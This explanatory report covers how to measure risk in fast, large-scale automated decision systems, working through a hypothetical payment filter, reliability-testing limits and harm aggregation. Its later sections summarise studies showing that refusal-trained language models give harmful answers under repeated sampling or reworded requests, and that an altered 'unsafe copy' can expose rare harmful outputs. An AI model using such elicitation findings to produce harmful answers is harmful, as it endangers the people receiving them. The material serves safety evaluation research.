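# Measuring the Risk of Automated Decision Systems That Act at High Speed and Large Scale

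## Risk as probability times impact, and what speed and scale change

An automated decision system is software that makes and carries out decisions, such as blocking a suspicious payment or buying and selling shares, without a person approving each one. Assessments of its risk usually start by multiplying the probability of a harm by the size of that harm. Engineers developed much of this method for single installations, such as dams and nuclear reactors. A decision system repeats one act thousands or millions of times a day, often faster than anyone can follow. This speed and repetition make some parts of the calculation easier and others much less reliable.

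Legal definitions differ over how much a person must do before a decision stops counting as automated. California's privacy regulator, the CPPA, applies its rules to technology that processes personal information and replaces, or substantially replaces, human decision-making. An employee's involvement takes a system outside those rules only if the employee knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision, according to Faegre Drinker's *CPPA Approves Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology*, a law firm's summary. Canada's federal rules are broader and also cover systems that only assist an official's judgment, whether they use fixed rules or advanced AI, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. The narrower definition is the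 useful one for questions of speed, because a clerk who must approve every output limits the speed of the whole process, however fast the software runs.

Speed and scale are separate properties. Speed is the number of decisions a system makes per second. Scale is the total number of decisions it makes over some period and the number of people they reach. A trading program might place thousands of orders in one second and none for the rest of the day. A tax authority might apply one rule once a year, taking weeks over it, and reach every taxpayer in the country. More can happen before anyone reacts when a system is fast, and an unlikely error has more chances to occur when the system operates at large scale.

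### The official definitions

*Article 3* of the EU's AI Act, as published online by the European Commission, defines risk as the "combination of the probability of an occurrence of harm and the severity of that ...". *Framing Risk* (2023), the opening chapter of the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), similarly defines it as a "composite measure of an event's probability of occurring and the magnitude or degree of" its consequences.

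*Risk management* (2018), the International Organization for Standardization's ISO 31000 guidelines, defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", and the effect can be good or bad. Two of the notes on its terms are directly relevant to systems that act repeatedly. Under the first, analysts can state likelihood as a frequency over a given period. Under the second, any consequence can escalate through cascading and cumulative effects.

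ISO and NIST are each revising one of these texts. ISO's *Risk management*, a committee draft of a third edition, will replace the 2018 guidelines once complete. According to NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2023), the White House asked in July 2025 for the removal of references to misinformation, diversity and climate change, none of which affects the meaning of risk.

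None of the three definitions requires multiplication. Under terms like "combination" and "composite measure", the analyst can choose how to calculate risk. The multiplication comes from engineering practice. TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, a textbook chapter, gives an often-used definition of risk as the probability of an undesired event multiplied by its consequences. Where several events are possible, the analyst calculates this product for each and adds the results. The sum is the expected loss, which is the average harm over many repetitions. Severity is the size of the harm an error does if it takes effect.

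Engineers generally state probability per year and consequence in money, so the expected loss, as TU Delft notes, is in euros per year. But a decision system's error rate (the share of its decisions that are wrong) is most naturally stated per decision. A loss of a fifth of a cent per decision may still be a large yearly sum, depending on how many decisions the system makes.

### Risk as a curve

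Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, proposed a definition that keeps more of the information. They were consultants who had worked on nuclear safety, and they began with three questions. What can happen? How likely is it? If it does happen, what are the consequences? Each possible answer is a triplet made up of a scenario *s*, its probability *p* and its consequence *x*. Risk is then the complete set of triplets:

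R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, for i = 1, 2, …, N

To graph the list, the analyst sorts the scenarios from least to most damaging and adds up the probabilities, starting from the bottom. The running total at each line is the probability of that much damage or more. The figures in the following table are invented, and the scenarios are mutually exclusive.

| Outcome of one year | Loss | Probability | Probability of this loss or a larger one | Probability × loss |
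|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor fault | $1,000 | 0.5 | 0.601 | $500 |
| Serious fault | $50,000 | 0.1 | 0.101 | $5,000 |
| Disaster | $5,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.001 | $5,000 |

Plotting the fourth column against the second gives a descending staircase. Kaplan and Garrick regard the staircase as an approximation to a smooth line, because an entry such as "serious fault" stands for a family of faults of slightly different sizes. They call the smooth line the risk curve. It shows the probability that total harm exceeds each possible amount. Nuclear engineers were already using such graphs, and the version that counts deaths dates from the 1960s, according to TU Delft.

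Kaplan and Garrick call the phrase "probability times consequence" misleading, and the table shows why. The serious fault and the disaster have the same product, $5,000, although a company could cover the first from small reserves and might not survive the second. For a single scenario, multiplication equates a rare disaster with a frequent small loss. For a list of scenarios, it gives the mean of the risk curve, here $10,500, which the company would not lose in any of the years described. Kaplan and Garrick hold that the curve itself is the risk, and they would change the phrase to "probability and consequence".

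Kaplan and Garrick's objection to expected loss has limits. An expected loss is a single figure, so it can go into a budget, and an analyst can add the expected losses of two systems without knowing how they interact. Two risk curves may cross, and then neither system is riskier at every level of damage. Kaplan and Garrick accept that a decision-maker can convert a curve into a single score by weighting each level of damage, but they warn that this loses a great deal of information. TU Delft keeps the expected value as its primary definition and recommends the curve as a companion, because a single value does not show whether the total comes from many small losses or a few enormous ones.

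Whether expected loss is a good summary of risk depends on the kind of error. If a system's errors are small, numerous and unrelated to one another, the total loss for the year will fall close to its mean, and proportionally closer as the number of decisions grows. Expected loss is then a good summary, and a better one for a system that makes millions of decisions than for one that makes a hundred. But errors may also be correlated, which means that one wrong decision makes another more likely to be wrong. A single fault can then spoil a large share of the decisions at once, and expected loss is a poor guide to such an event, because adding more decisions makes it bigger without making it more predictable.

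High volume also makes it harder to list the scenarios. Kaplan and Garrick ask for mutually exclusive categories, but individual wrong decisions don't exclude one another, because thousands can happen on the same day. Each scenario for a high-volume system therefore has to cover a whole period, such as a year with only routine errors, or a year in which one bad software release also runs for an afternoon. Its consequence is the total harm in that period. Most of the work of measuring the risk is getting from an error rate per decision to the probability of each yearly total, and no official definition includes a method for this.

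The total need not be only a sum of money. Kaplan and Garrick allow damage to have several dimensions. With two, the curve becomes a surface, and each point on it gives the probability of exceeding one amount of the first kind of damage and another amount of the second. For decisions about people, the obvious pair is the money lost and the number of people who lose it. The number of people matters because a million-dollar loss is a nuisance to each customer when spread over fifty thousand of them, but could ruin every one if there were only ten.

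They consider a single risk curve insufficient. They use "frequency" for the outcome of repeated trials and "probability" for a degree of confidence. An analyst may estimate that a fault will occur in 1% of software releases but be quite unsure of that estimate. Their fuller definition therefore gives each frequency its own probability distribution, which turns the single risk curve into a family of curves. An analyst can use these curves to find, for instance, a value that he or she is 90% confident the true frequency of a given loss does not exceed.

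### Speed and reach in the EU Code of Practice

European regulators have included properties such as speed in an official text on systemic risk, though without a way to calculate risk from them. Under the AI Act, systemic risk is specific to the most capable general-purpose AI models and has effects that can spread at scale. In Appendix 1.2.2 of its safety and security chapter, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) lists six characteristics that contribute to a risk being systemic. Most of the six have a fairly natural counterpart in a much simpler system, such as one that screens payments.

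| Characteristic in the Code | Meaning | Counterpart in payment screening |
|---|---|---|
| Capability-dependent | The risk grows with the model's capabilities, or appears only in the most capable models | No direct counterpart |
| Reach-dependent | The risk grows with the model's reach | Payments per day and customers affected |
| High velocity | Harm can arrive quickly, perhaps faster than countermeasures | Payments per second, set against the time needed to stop a fault |
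| Compounding or cascading | The risk can set off other risks or chain reactions | Further losses that follow from one blocked payment |
| Difficult or impossible to reverse | Repair takes extraordinary effort, or cannot be done | The part of a loss that no refund makes good |
| Asymmetric impact | A few actors or events can cause disproportionate harm | The number of payments that one bad update affects |

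The entry on velocity compares how fast a system makes decisions with how fast it can be stopped. The damage from a fault depends on how many decisions the system makes during the exposure window, which is the time from the start of the fault until the system stops doing harm. A system that makes ten thousand decisions a second may be fairly harmless if an alarm halts it within a millisecond, while one that makes ten decisions a second can do great damage if a fault goes unnoticed over a long weekend.

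The Code has no formula for how much worse a risk becomes when reach doubles, or for weighing irreversibility against velocity. Samwald and colleagues connect the list to the Act's definition by asking readers who are in doubt to interpret the appendix in light of the probability and severity of harm. Companies may express their estimate of a systemic risk as a probability distribution, a matrix with ranges of percentages and euros, or a single word such as "moderate". A company could therefore follow the Code in good faith without ever calculating how speed changes its estimate.

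There are decent reasons for the omission. NIST observes that experts have not agreed on robust ways to measure AI risk. Without that agreement, an official formula would give false precision. The Code is also voluntary and has a narrow audience. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, its chairs and vice-chairs say they drafted the chapter assuming that only about 5 to 15 providers of the most advanced models would come under these obligations. It applies to the models and not to the systems that other firms build, so it does not cover a bank's payment filter. The list can still help a bank decide what to consider when assessing such a filter, but the bank would need another source for the numbers.

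### A hypothetical payment-screening system

Suppose a large payment company uses a system that screens payments and blocks the ones it classifies as fraudulent. The figures in this example are also hypothetical, and they are round so that readers can check the arithmetic by hand.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Payments screened | 1,000,000 a day, evenly spread |
| Routine error (a legitimate payment blocked) | 1 in 10,000 decisions |
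| Severity of a routine error | $20 |
| Rare error | 1 in 100 million decisions |
| Severity of a rare error | $100,000 |
| Software updates | One a week |
| Chance that an update is faulty | 1% per update |
| Effect of a faulty version | It wrongly blocks 30% of payments |

A system that decides on a million payments a day makes between 11 and 12 decisions a second, and 365 million a year. That is slow for a computer, but a person could hardly read the details of one payment before the next dozen had gone through.

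The routine loss follows directly from the first three rows:

1,000,000 decisions a day × 1/10,000 = 100 wrong blocks a day

100 wrong blocks a day × $20 = $2,000 a day

$2,000 a day × 365 days = $730,000 a year

The same loss is $0.002 per decision, which seems negligible. All three amounts describe one risk in different units. A developer who reports that the system is right 99.99% of the time and a finance director who reports a loss of $730,000 a year are both correct about that risk.

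The figure of $730,000 is an expected loss in the sense that Kaplan and Garrick criticised, and it covers only one line of a longer list. It leaves out the rare $100,000 error and the faulty update. It also depends on rates that the example assumes. A real company would have to measure the routine rate of 1 in 10,000, presumably by tracing blocked payments and checking which were legitimate. A rate of 1 in 100 million is far harder to establish, because a test on a million past payments would most likely contain no such error. NIST cautions that laboratory measurements may differ from the risks that emerge in real use, and that failing to measure a risk does not show that the risk is low.

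A real company also cannot assume that its list is complete. Critics had raised this objection against a well-known study of reactor safety, and Kaplan and Garrick responded by suggesting one more category, "other", for everything the analysts had not thought of. The analysts would assign it a probability from the available evidence, including the fact that no such event has happened yet. That fact is weak evidence for a payment filter in its first month, and it would be weaker still if each weekly update changed the software enough to make its earlier record a poor guide.

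Several questions about the known part of the loss also remain open. The 100 wrong blocks a day may fall on 100 different customers or repeatedly on the same few. They may be spread through the day or come in a burst after a change in the data, and the yearly average would be the same either way. The table has no row for how many hours pass before somebody withdraws a faulty update, although the harm depends on it. It also has no row for human reviewers, who might catch some errors but would slow payments down. Even a complete estimate would not settle whether the company should run the system, which depends on how much fraud the filter stops and what limit the company or its regulator will set.

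## Estimating how often automated decisions go wrong

The payment example assumes that routine errors occur in 1 in 10,000 decisions and severe errors, which cost $100,000 each, in 1 in 100 million. One day's records are enough for a decent estimate of the routine rate, but measuring the severe rate could take years. Testing alone may never be enough for systems with stricter requirements.

### Why a probability needs a unit

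If a system makes a million decisions a day, a failure probability of one in a million means an average of one failure a day if it applies to each decision, or one in a million years if it applies to each year. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety equipment, therefore uses two measures. For equipment that has to act no more than once a year, such as an emergency shutdown system, it uses the probability of failure each time the equipment has to act. For equipment that acts more often or continuously, it uses the number of dangerous failures per hour. The standard divides both scales into four safety integrity levels (SIL), each ten times stricter than the one before.

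| Level | Rarely used equipment: failures per demand | Frequently used equipment: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The danger from a shutdown system depends on how often the plant needs it and how often it fails. According to Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?*, designers calculate the permitted failure probability from the demand rate and the tolerable accident rate. If a boiler overheats once in ten years and the owner will tolerate one explosion in 10,000 years, the shutdown system may fail on at most 1 demand in 1,000. For a system in continuous use, the hourly rate of dangerous failures is the accident rate.

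A payment filter is in continuous use, so its error rates per decision need converting:

1,000,000 decisions a day ÷ 24 ≈ 41,667 decisions an hour

41,667 × 1/10,000 ≈ 4.2 routine errors an hour

41,667 × 1/100,000,000 ≈ 0.00042 severe errors an hour, or one in 2,400 hours

IEC 61508 covers physical safety, not blocked payments, but its two scales show how much the choice of unit matters. The severe rate of 10⁻⁸ per decision is a thousand times lower than the strictest per-demand limit. Expressed per hour, the same rate is about 40 times higher than the loosest hourly limit. A vendor who used the per-demand column would make the filter look excellent, but that column is for equipment that acts once a year or less.

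Some failure rates are better stated in units other than hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, suggest stating the reliability of flight controls per flight, because the danger is greatest at take-off and landing. A payment company whose errors cluster after each weekly release might prefer a rate per release.

### The chance of at least one error

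A small probability per decision can become a near certainty over a year. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper from NASA, derive the formula in a few lines. If each decision is wrong with probability *p*, it is right with probability 1 − *p*. If decisions are independent, the probability that *n* of them in a row are all right is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The probability of at least one error is what remains:

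P(at least one error) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ ≈ 1 − e^(−np)

The approximation holds when *p* is small and *n* is large, and *np* is the expected number of errors. The results below are for the filter's severe errors, where *p* is 1 in 100 million.

| Period | Decisions | Expected severe errors | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1 million | 0.01 | 1% |
| 30 days | 30 million | 0.3 | 26% |
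| 100 days | 100 million | 1 | 63% |
| 1 year | 365 million | 3.65 | 97% |

If severe errors average one per 100 days, 37% of 100-day periods would pass without one. Over a year, the company should plan for several.

The same arithmetic explains why aviation sets such low limits on failure rates. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a limit of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour still gives roughly a 10% chance of at least one failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. Each aircraft also carries several critical systems.

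The formula requires the same *p* for every decision, and it fails if errors are correlated. Butler and Finelli note that the problem is even harder if the probability changes over time, because testers would have to measure it separately at each point in time.

### What a clean test record proves

High volume makes the rate of common errors easier to estimate. The filter makes about 100 routine errors a day, and a count of independent events typically varies by about its square root, which here is 10. One day's count therefore gives the routine rate to within about 20%, with 95% confidence. A six-hour count of 25 errors gives it to within about 40%. A firm that screened only 100 payments a day would need 27 years to count 100 routine errors, and the large company would need the same time to count 100 severe ones. These estimates assume that staff can tell which blocked payments were legitimate.

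With rare errors, testers usually have no failures to count and must work from their absence. The usual statement is a bound with 95% confidence. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, explain what it means: if the true rate were above the bound, a clean run of that length would have had at most a 5% chance of occurring. The bound follows from the formula for no errors:

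(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

np ≈ −ln 0.05 ≈ 3

p ≈ 3/n

Under the statistical rule of three, if a system makes no severe errors in n independent tests, the 95% upper confidence bound on its severe error rate is about 3/n. For a system that handles a million payments a day, three million tests without a severe error, equal to three days of payments, give an upper bound of one in a million. That rate would still allow an average of one severe error a day.

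Lowering the bound to 1 in 100 million takes 300 million payments without a severe error, or 300 days. A filter whose true rate was exactly 1 in 100 million would make three severe errors on average over that many payments, and would have only a 5% chance of passing the test by making none. Even a filter with a tenth of that rate would pass only about 74% of the time. Developers who want to prove a given rate by testing therefore need a system whose true rate is considerably lower than the one they claim.

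The weekly updates in the example make the error rate harder to estimate. If the company treats each version as new software, it has only seven million payments on which to judge it. After a week with no severe errors, the rule of three gives an upper bound equivalent to about 156 severe errors a year, compared with the 3.65 that the example assumes.

Self-driving cars show the same contrast between common and rare events. Waymo's cars had driven more than 20 million autonomous miles by 2020, according to Zhao and colleagues. If some type of minor collision happens once in 100,000 miles, about 200 would have occurred over that distance, enough to estimate their rate to within about 14%. For fatal crashes, even 20 million miles without a death would only rule out rates above one death in about 6.7 million miles. Zhao and colleagues mention one death in 10 billion miles as the kind of rate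 such cars might eventually achieve. Demonstrating that rate would take 30 billion miles without a death, 1,500 times the distance Waymo had driven.

### The limits of testing

Butler and Finelli argued that testing cannot feasibly demonstrate that the most critical software is reliable enough. They considered a system that may fail with a probability of 10⁻⁹ during a ten-hour mission, which implies an average of about 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, between failures. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would still wait an average of 114 years to see one failure.

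For the same mission requirement, a system that makes decisions faster must make each one more reliably. A flight computer that handles ten inputs a second processes 360,000 of them in ten hours, so the probability of failure on each input can be at most 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵. Butler and Finelli calculated the expected test time for several speeds, keeping the mission requirement fixed and allowing a tenth of a second to test each input.

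| Inputs handled | Expected test time |
|---|---|
| 10 a second | 1.14 million years |
| 1 a minute | 1,900 years |
| 1 an hour | 31.7 years |
| 1 a day | 1.32 years |
| 1 a month | 16 days |

They regard the lower rows as optimistic, because systems that handle fewer inputs usually take longer over each one.

Testing still takes too long when programmers fix faults as they appear. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from a program whose failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 as programmers removed six bugs. The program would meet the flight requirement once programmers had removed 23 bugs, but testers would need about 340,000 years to find the last of them. Littlewood and Strigini saw the same diminishing returns in a command and control system. Between its 40th and 130th failures, total testing time grew almost twelvefold while the average time to the next failure grew less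 than fourfold. Testers find the faults that cause the most failures first, so each later fault takes longer to find, and fixing it improves the system less.

Littlewood and Strigini also looked at what an observer with no prior opinion should conclude from a clean record. After *t₀* hours without failure, the probability of surviving another *t* hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After a thousand hours without a failure, a system therefore has only an even chance of running another thousand without one. To give it the same chance of running a million hours without failure, an observer must have more or less believed before testing that it would last that long.

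Computers have since become much faster, and the number of tests required is no longer always the main obstacle. The flight computer's requirement corresponds to one failure in 360 trillion inputs. If a simulated input took a microsecond, a thousand machines could run that many in about four days. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back at their earlier paper, acknowledge this improvement but say the doubt is now whether testers can trust the simulation and whatever decides if each output is correct. A payment company could replay a billion old payments over a weekend, but the replay alone would not reveal which of the blocked ones were fraudulent.

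The 2011 paper also corrects a common misreading of the original, which other authors had cited as setting a fixed limit, such as 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ failures per demand, on what anyone can demonstrate. Littlewood and Strigini say they proposed no such number, because the limit depends on the system and on how much testing its owner can afford. For the payment filter, 300 days of clean operation is expensive but possible. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing of software at SIL 4 but also recognises that such tests can hardly demonstrate extreme reliability.

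### Adding evidence from before the test

If testing alone provides too little evidence, analysts can combine it with what engineers already know, for example from building similar systems or verifying a simple safety mechanism line by line. Bayesian statistics does this by having the analyst state a degree of belief in each possible failure rate before the test, then revise those beliefs in light of the results.

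Littlewood and Strigini considered this reply in 1993 and found that it helped less than people hoped. If a development process has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, and the observer began with no opinion of it, the expected probability that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). For the payment company, 98 good updates in a row, nearly two years of weekly releases, would support a 1% chance that the next is faulty. The example assumes that same 1% chance, which is a modest claim by the standards of safety engineering.

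Zhao and colleagues offer a more careful version, which they call conservative Bayesian inference. Standard Bayesian methods require a complete set of prior beliefs, and an analyst who has to invent most of them may bring in optimism without noticing. Zhao and colleagues ask only for a statement such as "I am 90% confident that the rate is below this goal". They then search all the sets of beliefs that fit the statement and use the one that gives the least favourable answer. Let θ be the prior confidence, ε the goal and *p* the weaker bound that the analyst wants to claim. When no failures occur, their result reduces to

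confidence = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

In this worst case, a good system only just meets its goal, and a bad system has an error rate just above the claimed bound, where it is most likely to pass the test by luck.

Suppose the payment company wants 95% confidence that severe errors are rarer than 1 in 100 million, and its engineers aimed for 1 in a billion. If they are 90% confident beforehand that they met this goal, the formula requires 83 million clean payments instead of the rule of three's 300 million. If they are only 50% confident, it requires 327 million, and if they are 95% confident, it requires none. Zhao and colleagues stress that the two kinds of 95% confidence differ in meaning, but the comparison shows that the number of payments required depends heavily on prior confidence. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) also finds that this method could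 make the necessary testing feasible for an autonomous vehicle, provided that confidence is already fairly high.

The argument then depends on whether the engineers' 90% confidence is justified. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing that confidence on the record of similar systems and on simple safety mechanisms, such as one that brings a car to a stop. The payment company's equivalent might be a short fixed rule that exempts payrolls from automatic blocking. There is reason to discount such confidence. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, observes that expensive analyses have often been wrong when they claimed that accidents were extremely improbable.

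Recent work tries to carry evidence across software changes, which matters a great deal for a filter that is updated weekly. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes methods that count safe operation before a change as evidence about the new version, if the analyst can justify assuming that the change was an improvement. As Littlewood and Strigini warned, a bad repair can make a system worse by any amount. The 2026 paper also describes staged deployment, in which a vehicle's use is limited at first and expanded as its safe record grows. A payment company could do this by sending 1% of payments to a new version first, but at 10,000 payments a day the severe error would go undetected for years.

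### Forecasting rare behaviour from near misses

A test that records only success or failure discards the information in a near miss. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use that information to predict failures in language models, the software behind chatbots. Because a language model can answer the same query differently each time, they measure each test query's elicitation probability, the chance that the answer shows some unwanted behaviour. A test that samples one answer per query would almost certainly miss a query that produces a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts, but that query's elicitation probability is still measurable.

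Their forecast starts with a sample of queries and an elicitation probability *p* for each. They convert each probability into a score, −log(−log *p*), which rises with the probability. They then plot each of the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, gives reason to expect these points to lie near a straight line under fairly general conditions. They fit the line by least squares, extend it to the number of queries expected in real use, and convert the score at that point back into a probability.

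A straight line on this scale means that each tenfold increase in queries shrinks the exponent of the probability by the same factor. In the following invented example, the exponent shrinks by a third in the measured part, from −6 to −4, and the forecast repeats that reduction at each step.

| Share of queries | Elicitation probability they reach | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Measured |
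| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 60 | Forecast |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 15 | Forecast |

The earlier formula, with a different *p* for each query, then gives the chance of at least one harmful answer. Jones and colleagues found that this chance can be high even when no single query is very dangerous.

The main experiment tested Anthropic's Claude models on 100,000 generated queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. Each forecast used a sample of 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they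 make a system look safer than it is.

The average error, however, was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average and the 72% cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 3,000. The probabilities were small, so the absolute errors stayed under 0.02. Forecasts of how many queries would exceed a given level of danger were more accurate, with an average error below one order of magnitude.

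For most of these tests, Jones and colleagues measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence or keyword, which takes little computation but misses the same information when it is worded differently. In a smaller test with full sampled answers, they correctly predicted 75% of the time whether any query would exceed a probability of one half. They never forecast more than three orders of magnitude beyond their samples, and they assumed throughout that test queries and real queries came from the same source.

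*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) analyses why the forecast goes wrong. Part of the error is noise from using only a few top scores, which pushes the forecast slightly too high at the usual settings. The true curve may also bend away from the line in either direction. The error is worse when the sample happens to miss a rare and dangerous kind of query that occurs in real use. The line then describes only the ordinary queries, and the forecast can be far too low.

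A test of the method used real user messages labeled "toxic" and measured the probability that a model's response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one case, chosen to illustrate a large error, a forecast from 250 messages of the highest probability among 2,050 others was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low. The second set was less than ten times as large as the first, so the size of the extrapolation alone cannot explain the error.

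A more sophisticated forecasting method might not help, because common queries may reveal little about rare ones. Schwarzer and Niekum instead retrain the model so that its failures follow the line more closely. This cut the squared forecast error by a factor of 14 to 60 in two artificial settings. On the toxic messages, the median improvement was a factor of 3.3.

A company could apply the same idea to a payment filter that gives each payment a fraud score and blocks those above a threshold. Payments that score just below the threshold and later prove legitimate are the near misses. The company could extrapolate from them to estimate how often the filter blocks legitimate payments, though a filter tested in ordinary weeks might never have scored the unusual payments of a public holiday.

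### Making rare errors common during the test

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) observe in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that one answer per query is a poor test of a language model. They put 313 harmful requests to five models that their developers had trained to refuse such requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it gave only its most likely answer to each. When it answered each request 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

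Sampling on that scale is expensive, so Angell and colleagues use importance sampling, an old method for studying rare events. They make an unsafe copy of the model by altering its internal activity, adjust the copy to stay reasonably close to the original, and sample answers from it. Each harmful answer then counts in proportion to how likely the original was to produce it:

weight = probability under the original model / probability under the unsafe copy

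Suppose 100 of 500 answers sampled from the copy are harmful, and the original was a thousand times less likely than the copy to give each of them. The estimate is 100/500 × 1/1,000, or 1 in 5,000. At that rate, 500 ordinary samples from the original would include no harmful answer about 90% of the time. Angell and colleagues report that their method matches ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and that 500 samples are enough to estimate probabilities around 1 in 10,000.

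They could check their estimates only against ordinary samples of 10,000 answers, and they excluded requests for which those samples contained no harmful answer. By the rule of three, a sample of that size with no harmful answers cannot rule out a rate of 3 in 10,000. Some of their estimates are far lower, including one of 5 in a trillion, and no direct test supports those. The method also requires access to the model's internals and relies on another language model to judge which answers are harmful. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) offers an alternative that needs no unsafe copy. According to Angell and colleagues, however, its experiments mostly concern the readability of text from a small model trained on children's stories.

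Rewording a request can greatly change the risk of a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 ordinary paraphrases of each request, without trying to trick the model being tested. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated probability of a harmful answer from the model Phi-4 rose from about 1 in a million to 19% with the most dangerous wording. An estimate for one wording is therefore a nearly useless guide to what users will meet. Estimates from 30% of the paraphrases predicted the worst cases among the other 70% fairly well. But the split was random, so different wordings of the same request presumably appeared in both groups, and the result does not show how well the method would work on new kinds of request.

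The inputs often change in real use. Jones and colleagues point out that attackers adapt to a model and users find new uses for it, but they leave both problems to later research. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) warns that such shifts, whether deliberate or accidental, can make catastrophic failures much more common.

The payment company could similarly test its filter by concentrating on the riskiest payments. Suppose all its severe errors involve payrolls, which make up 1 payment in 10,000, and the filter gets 1 payroll in 10,000 wrong. The overall rate is then 1 in 100 million, but the company could establish it with 30,000 error-free payroll tests instead of 300 million ordinary ones. The smaller test is enough only if the company is right about where the severe errors occur and payrolls stay rare. If new business clients raised the share of payrolls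 to 1 payment in 100, the severe error rate would rise a hundredfold, to one a day, even if the software stayed the same.

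## Adding up harm across decisions and people

The estimate of $2,000 a day for the payment filter's routine errors is the number of errors multiplied by the average harm per error. It measures all harms in dollars and assumes that two errors do exactly twice the damage of one, and that a dollar lost matters equally whoever loses it. These assumptions are safe for a company estimating its refund bill, but they can fail badly when the aim is to measure how the errors affect customers.

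### Who bears the loss

If 100 customers lose $20 each, most of them will be annoyed. If one customer loses the whole $2,000, she may be unable to pay her rent. Economists often model this difference by assuming that well-being rises with the logarithm of wealth, so that a dollar matters more to someone who has fewer of them. For customers with $2,500 in savings, the two losses compare as follows:

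100 losses of $20: 100 × ln(2,500/2,480) ≈ 0.80

1 loss of $2,000: ln(2,500/500) ≈ 1.61

On this scale, the single loss does twice as much harm as the hundred small ones combined. If each customer had only $2,100, it would do more than three times as much harm as the small ones.

Small errors can also do serious damage if they repeatedly affect the same household. Suppose a family has $70 left each month after rent and bills, and each wrong block costs it $20 in late fees. Three errors in a month leave it with $10, and a fourth leaves it $10 short of the rent. If the landlord then starts an eviction that costs the family $5,000, the fourth error has done about 250 times as much damage as each of the others. If the same four errors had been spread across four such families, the total loss would have been $80.

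How often this happens depends on whether the errors repeatedly affect the same people. Suppose the filter checks payments for a million customers who each make one payment a day. The table compares errors spread at random across all customers with errors that affect only 1,000 of them, perhaps because the filter misclassifies regular transfers to relatives abroad.

| | Errors fall at random | Errors fall on 1,000 customers |
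|---|---|---|
| Wrong blocks a day | 100 | 100 |
| Loss a day | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Error rate for the customers at risk | 1 in 10,000 payments | 1 in 10 payments |
| Customers with four or more wrong blocks in 30 days | About one in 30,000 years | About 350 every 30 days |

A company that tracked only the daily total would see no difference between these two situations. Harm can also be concentrated on one person if several companies' systems reject them.

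Harms too small for any individual to complain about can still be large in total. If the filter made every payment three seconds slower, customers would together wait 833 hours a day, or about 304,000 hours a year. At $20 an hour, that time is worth $6.1 million, more than eight times the $730,000 a year from routine errors. But whether a three-second wait is a harm is debatable, since few people could have done anything with the time, so an analyst needs a rule for what counts as a harm before adding harms up.

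### Harm measured against a default

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, define harm as a shortfall from a default, meaning an outcome that the person could reasonably expect. An action harms someone only if it causes an outcome worse than the default and another available action would have led to a better one. The amount of harm is

harm = (the default or the best available alternative, whichever is lower) − the actual outcome

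and it is zero if this comes out negative. One of their examples is a restaurant tip on a $100 bill, where 20% is customary. A diner who has only $5 in cash and leaves $1 harms the waiter by the equivalent of $4, because $5 was the most she could have given. A diner who has $30 and leaves $20 does the waiter no harm, although he would have been happier with $30.

For the payment filter, a natural default is that legitimate payments go through. Under that default, blocking a legitimate payment harms the customer, but blocking a thief's payment harms nobody, because the thief could not reasonably expect it to succeed.

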